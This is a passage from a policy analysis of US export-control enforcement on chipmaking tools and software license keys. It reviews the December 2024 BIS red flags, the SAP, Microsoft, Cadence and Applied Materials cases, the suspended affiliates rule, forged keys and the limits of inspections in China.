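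### Red Flags 22 and 23

BIS uses the term "red flag" for a sign that an export may be going to a forbidden user, use or destination. The supplier must investigate it before going ahead. If doubts remain, the supplier should drop the deal or put the facts before BIS, for instance in a license application. A red flag does not create a new license requirement, but it matters because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness when a supplier chooses to ignore the facts.

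Two of the eight red flags that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added in December 2024 mainly concern machines already in place. Red Flag 22 applies when someone asks for help with an item that needs an export license from the United States or another country, and the supplier is unsure whether anyone obtained one. BIS gives the example of an item whose license application would have faced a presumption of denial because of its user or destination. A supplier that services, installs or upgrades the item anyway risks breaking section 764.2(e), which forbids acting with knowledge of a violation.

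Suppose an ordinary deposition tool went to a company on the Entity List without the required export license, and the company later sold the tool to an unlisted factory that makes only older chips. The factory then asks the toolmaker for a new software key, which it could normally receive without an export license. Because the tool's history includes a violation, the toolmaker has to stop and check. The toolmaker would not have this problem with a tool the same factory bought new in 2018, when the sale needed no license.

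The red flag covers more cases because it also mentions other countries' licenses. An American company that makes light sources for Dutch scanners would have to ask whether the Netherlands had licensed a scanner before helping to repair it.

Red Flag 23 covers a request to service or upgrade an item that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, if that use would normally need an export license. It fits the third-party scanner upgrades reported in 2025. A field engineer who finds an unfamiliar stage or sensor in a machine would have to find out what the factory now makes with that machine. It is less clear whether the red flag covers alterations by the factory's own engineers, who may not count as a third party.

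Both red flags depend on somebody asking the supplier for help. A factory that has rebuilt its scanner has a good reason not to ask, so Red Flag 23 may stop suppliers from helping with altered machines without revealing many of those machines.

### SAP and Microsoft

The German business software company SAP let updates go to Iran mostly through neglect. Between 2010 and 2017, users there downloaded its American-made software, upgrades and patches more than 20,000 times, according to the law firm Willkie (2021). SAP had no filter to block downloads from Iran, and senior executives knew this. The Bureau of Industry and Security brought its own charges over software, upgrades and patches that SAP sent to several sanctioned countries between December 2009 and September 2019.

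Hunton's *SAP Non-Prosecution Agreement Signals a New Standard for Compliance* describes the settlement of April 29, 2021, as the end of a three-year investigation that began when SAP itself reported the violations. SAP agreed to pay more than $8 million in penalties and had spent over $27 million fixing its procedures. In return, the Department of Justice agreed not to prosecute.

Willkie counts 190 apparent violations of the Iran sanctions in the same period as the 20,000 downloads. The number of violations in a settlement is therefore a poor measure of how much software was exported.

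Microsoft's case is more relevant to keys because it involved activating software licenses. In April 2023 the company agreed to pay about $3.3 million to the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The Treasury counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which Microsoft companies sold software licenses, activated them or provided related services for sanctioned customers and for users in places such as Iran, Syria and Crimea. The Commerce Department's smaller part of the case concerned software agreements that gave two Russian organizations on the Entity List access to Microsoft programs.

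Microsoft also disclosed its violations voluntarily. It sold much of this software through resellers and did not always know the final customer, and some employees in Russia deliberately got around its checks. The Treasury treated activation as a violation about 20 months before BIS issued its paragraph on software keys, but it did so under sanctions law, which bans many services as well as exports, so the case is a weak precedent for a case involving a Chinese chip factory.

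Toolmakers should find it easier to avoid both companies' mistakes because they serve a few thousand known machines rather than millions of anonymous users, and they usually deal with the factory directly. But an automatic download or renewal system could still cause the same problems if it isn't linked to the latest Entity List.

### Cadence

For more than five years, Cadence supplied design tools to a Chinese military university without the required export license. BIS had listed the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in February 2015 because of its supercomputers, which the US government believed were used in work on nuclear explosions. The sales went through a customer called the Central South CAD Center, which BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* identifies as an alias of the university. Cadence's database gave the center's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha.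 That address does not exist, but the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road.

BIS counted 56 sales and loans to the center, worth about $45.3 million. Most of the value was in specialized hardware and reusable chip designs. Software sold separately made up only $2.6 million.

Some Cadence employees knew who the customer was. On the day of the listing, the company's export control officer told staff that sales to the university would need a license, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use only the center's name in English because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence employees installed hardware on the university's campus, and sales staff earned commissions for meeting their quotas.

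The company's American lawyers found the connection in September 2020, when a change in the rules on military customers led them to check accounts more closely. They stopped sales to the center. But Cadence then agreed to move the center's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared some staff with the center, and kept transferring software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021.

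Phytium was not yet on the Entity List, but the transfer was still illegal because Cadence had reason to know that the items had reached the university without an export license. BIS relied on General Prohibition Ten, which forbids a company to transfer or service an item once it knows of a violation connected with that item. Red Flag 22 applies the same principle to used tools.

Cadence agreed to plead guilty in July 2025. After the two agencies credited part of each other's penalties, it had to pay more than $140 million. The company had not voluntarily disclosed the violations to the Justice Department's National Security Division, and the department did not explain in its announcement how investigators learned of them. It gave Cadence only partial credit for cooperation, in part because the company had not made certain employees in China available for interviews.

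A smaller part of the BIS case gives the best evidence on keys. Between 2016 and 2021, Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron could still download Cadence software after BIS had listed them. Cadence had procedures for cutting off listed customers, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading. The companies did not receive keys for most of the software they downloaded, so they could not run that software without another way to unlock it.

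In the Cadence case, withholding keys limited the damage from a failure elsewhere. BIS still charged the company over the downloads because sending the software was illegal whether or not the customer could use it.

### Applied Materials

Applied Materials broke the rules because its compliance department made a legal mistake. On September 25, 2020, BIS informed the company by letter that it needed an export license to send certain items to SMIC. Applied Materials was already preparing to move some of its ion implanter production from Massachusetts to South Korea. The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

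The company partly built each machine in Massachusetts and shipped it to South Korea with the remaining parts, including the operating software. Workers there finished and tested the machine before it went on to SMIC. The compliance department believed this work "substantially transformed" the machine into a foreign product outside US jurisdiction. That test comes from customs law and is not in the export regulations. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees lifted the block by hand whenever a shipment passed the department's checklist.

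Applied Materials made 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two more. In early 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the goods, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the maximum the law allowed. According to TrendForce, the company said that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed related investigations without taking action. BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules, whereas Cadence's staff had hidden their customer's identity.

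The fine was about 1 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2022. Its business with SMIC was worth more than $1 billion a year, including $112 million to $150 million from ion implanters. If the company kept half of each sale as profit, a purely calculating seller would have found the shipments worthwhile unless it expected to be caught more than one time in four:

0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.25

The maximum civil fine per violation is the larger of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum of several hundred thousand dollars, so a cheap software key carries a higher risk relative to its price. But a vendor might still send the key to protect much larger future sales.

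BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it as long as Applied Materials pays on time and completes two audits. About 90 percent of the company's revenue came from abroad, so the ban would do far more harm than the fine. Such a threat works well on a large toolmaker but would mean little to a trader who can close one company and open another.

The last attempted shipment was in July 2022, and the government began asking questions soon after. Tom's Hardware quotes a company filing that lists a first subpoena in August 2022 and several more up to May 2024. Applied Materials disclosed the inquiry in October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023), but it attracted wide attention only when Reuters reported on it 13 months later.

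### How long the cases took

| Company | Period of the violations | First known step toward a case | Settlement or plea | Time since the first violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAP | 2009–2019 | Company's own disclosure | April 2021 | 11 years |
| Microsoft | 2012–2019 | Company's own disclosure | April 2023 | Nearly 11 years |
| Cadence | 2015–2021 | Company lawyers' review in 2020 | July 2025 | Nearly 10 years |
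| Applied Materials | 2020–2022 | Subpoena in August 2022 | Early 2026 | Just over 5 years |

All these violations ended before December 2024, so none of the four cases tests section 734.19(b), the paragraph on software keys. If a vendor unlawfully renewed a key in early 2025 and the case took as long as the one against Applied Materials, a settlement would appear around 2030. A lack of published cases before then would be weak evidence that vendors comply.

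The delay also weakens enforcement as a way of protecting a technological lead. SMIC was pressing for its ion implanters because they were the bottleneck in expanding one of its factories. It received them in 2021 and 2022, and the 2026 penalty did not recover them.

### Shell buyers and used tools

The Cadence case shows that a simple alias can work well when the vendor's sales staff go along with it. Two of the newer red flags address less obvious ways of hiding a customer's ties to a restricted company. Under Red Flag 24, a supplier should check a new customer whose managers or leading engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Red Flag 25 concerns a new customer that wants an item or service designed for a former customer now on that list.

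Intermediaries can also buy openly and then supply a listed organization. Kharon, which researches sanctions and export risks, describes how a firm called Haucore supplied a laser diode in 2021 to an institute of China's nuclear weapons complex. BIS had listed the institute's parent academy a year earlier.

A front company is less useful for obtaining a software key than for buying a laser diode. A diode works in anyone's equipment, but the vendor often ties a key to one machine and can ask where that machine is. An office with no factory would struggle to explain why it needs a key for an inspection tool. A real factory is harder for the vendor to screen if it is not on the Entity List itself but belongs to a listed group. The factory can answer truthfully about its own machine, and the vendor may have no way to tell whether the group later moves the tool or shares what it learns from the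 vendor's support.

The buyer of a used tool may need to go to the original vendor for lawful software, as KLA's resale terms require, and Red Flag 22 then gives the vendor a reason to investigate. But if the tool's software still works and has no expiry date, the buyer may never need a new key. In that case, the rule on keys doesn't help BIS detect an illegal sale or transfer of the machine, though BIS can still punish one.

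### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

The Entity List normally covers only the companies it names. A legally separate subsidiary can usually receive items that its parent cannot, unless another control applies. Applied Materials, for example, kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that BIS had not listed.

On September 29, 2025, BIS issued a rule to close this gap. The rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). The stakes of all listed owners are added together, so a factory is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 25 percent.

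The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) described the extension as more time for the two countries' trade truce.

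For now, a vendor can renew a key for an unlisted subsidiary without an export license, unless another rule requires one. The controls on advanced-node factories and the restrictions on the most sensitive software still apply. If the affiliates rule returns in January, the next renewal for a majority-owned subsidiary will need a license, so any subsidiary with an expiring key has a reason to ask for a long renewal before January 10.

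The affiliates rule would give vendors more certainty but also more work, because they would have to trace the owners of Chinese factories, including indirect shareholders. A listed group could also avoid the rule by reducing its stake to 49 percent. Still, ownership is easier to check than a factory's promise about what it will make. For software keys, the rule probably matters more than further action against front companies, because real factories are the customers most able to pass a vendor's checks.

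### Copied software and forged keys

A customer that already has a copy of a program may try to run it with a counterfeit key. Synopsys has brought several lawsuits in US courts over this. It sued the American network equipment company Ubiquiti in 2017 and InnoGrit, a designer of storage chips with offices in California and China, in 2019, alleging that both had used counterfeit keys to run its design software.

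These lawsuits show that some companies bypass the locks on expensive professional software, even when they could have bought a license, but not how common forgery is in China. Synopsys could sue only after it had detected the use, and only if the defendant was within an American court's jurisdiction.

The Cadence downloads add to the concern because Huawei and SMIC had obtained software for which they mostly lacked keys. BIS's order contains no evidence that either company forged a key, but a company in that position would need a forged one.

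The implications for factory tools are less clear. Design software runs on ordinary computers, and many customers use the same program. A method that defeats the lock for one customer may work for the others, which gives a forger a large market for the same work. Software inside an etch tool or scanner runs on that machine's own control computer, and the country may have only a few dozen machines of the same model and configuration. The owner also takes a greater risk, since a fault could ruin wafers or damage equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

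On the other hand, the factory has the machine and can work on it for as long as it likes without connecting it to a network. The engineers who rebuilt older scanners with parts from the secondary market presumably had to deal with the control software too. A factory that has already lost its vendor's support doesn't risk losing it by forging a key, as a customer in good standing would. The factories with the most to gain from forging keys are therefore the ones the US government most wants to restrict.

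The lawsuits are good evidence that software keys can fail, but a poor basis for estimating how often keys for factory tools would fail. A forged key restores access only to the version the factory already has. It does not provide the next update or replace a specialist who knows why a machine has drifted.

### Inspections in China

Only a handful of BIS's officers work abroad, and they can inspect a Chinese factory only if China's commerce ministry agrees. Ministry officials normally attend the visit. In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to put pressure on governments that refuse. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List.

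A visit can confirm that a machine is where the exporter said it would be, but it is much less useful for checking software. An inspector would need access to the tool's control computer, and probably the vendor's help, to determine which version is running and whether the key is genuine. A factory could also use a program between visits and remove it before the next one.

For keys, the toolmaker's records in the United States are a better source of evidence than an inspection in China. BIS based much of its case against Applied Materials on the company's internal emails and documents. This approach is harder when the employees who know most about the customer are in China, as they were in the Cadence investigation.

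The agency does not seem to have planned for a large new workload. In the December 2024 rule, it estimated that the changes would add 75 license applications a year. It attributed the increase to the controls on memory chips, the new red flags and the new product rules, and did not mention software keys. The estimate would make sense if most keys never expire or if one export license covers all of a customer's renewals. If many tools have yearly keys, the estimate may be far too low.

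### Violations that leave no record

The four cases involve large companies with offices, assets or customers in the United States. Two of the companies reported themselves, and a third company's lawyers uncovered the problem. A Chinese factory that copies a program for its own use has no reason to investigate or report itself. A trader who sells a few used tools and then closes the business may leave no records for BIS to subpoena. Foreign suppliers outside US jurisdiction are also absent from the cases, because supplying the same factory may be legal for them.

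The enforcement record therefore does not show how common evasion is. Four cases would mean eight comparable violators if the authorities caught half of them, and 200 if they caught one in fifty. A rise in cases could come from more violations or from better enforcement.

The cases are also only partly relevant to chipmaking software. SAP and Microsoft sold general business software, and Cadence sold chip design software. Applied Materials is the only maker of chipmaking equipment among them, and BIS penalized it for shipping machines rather than for sending keys or updates.

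A random check of toolmakers' renewals against the Entity List would give a much better estimate, at least for the companies that keep such records. The closest effort now under way is a pair of audits that Applied Materials must complete of its exports to China in 2026 and 2027. The reports are due to BIS in July 2027 and July 2028. The order requires the company to audit exports of chipmaking equipment, so the reports may not cover software keys.
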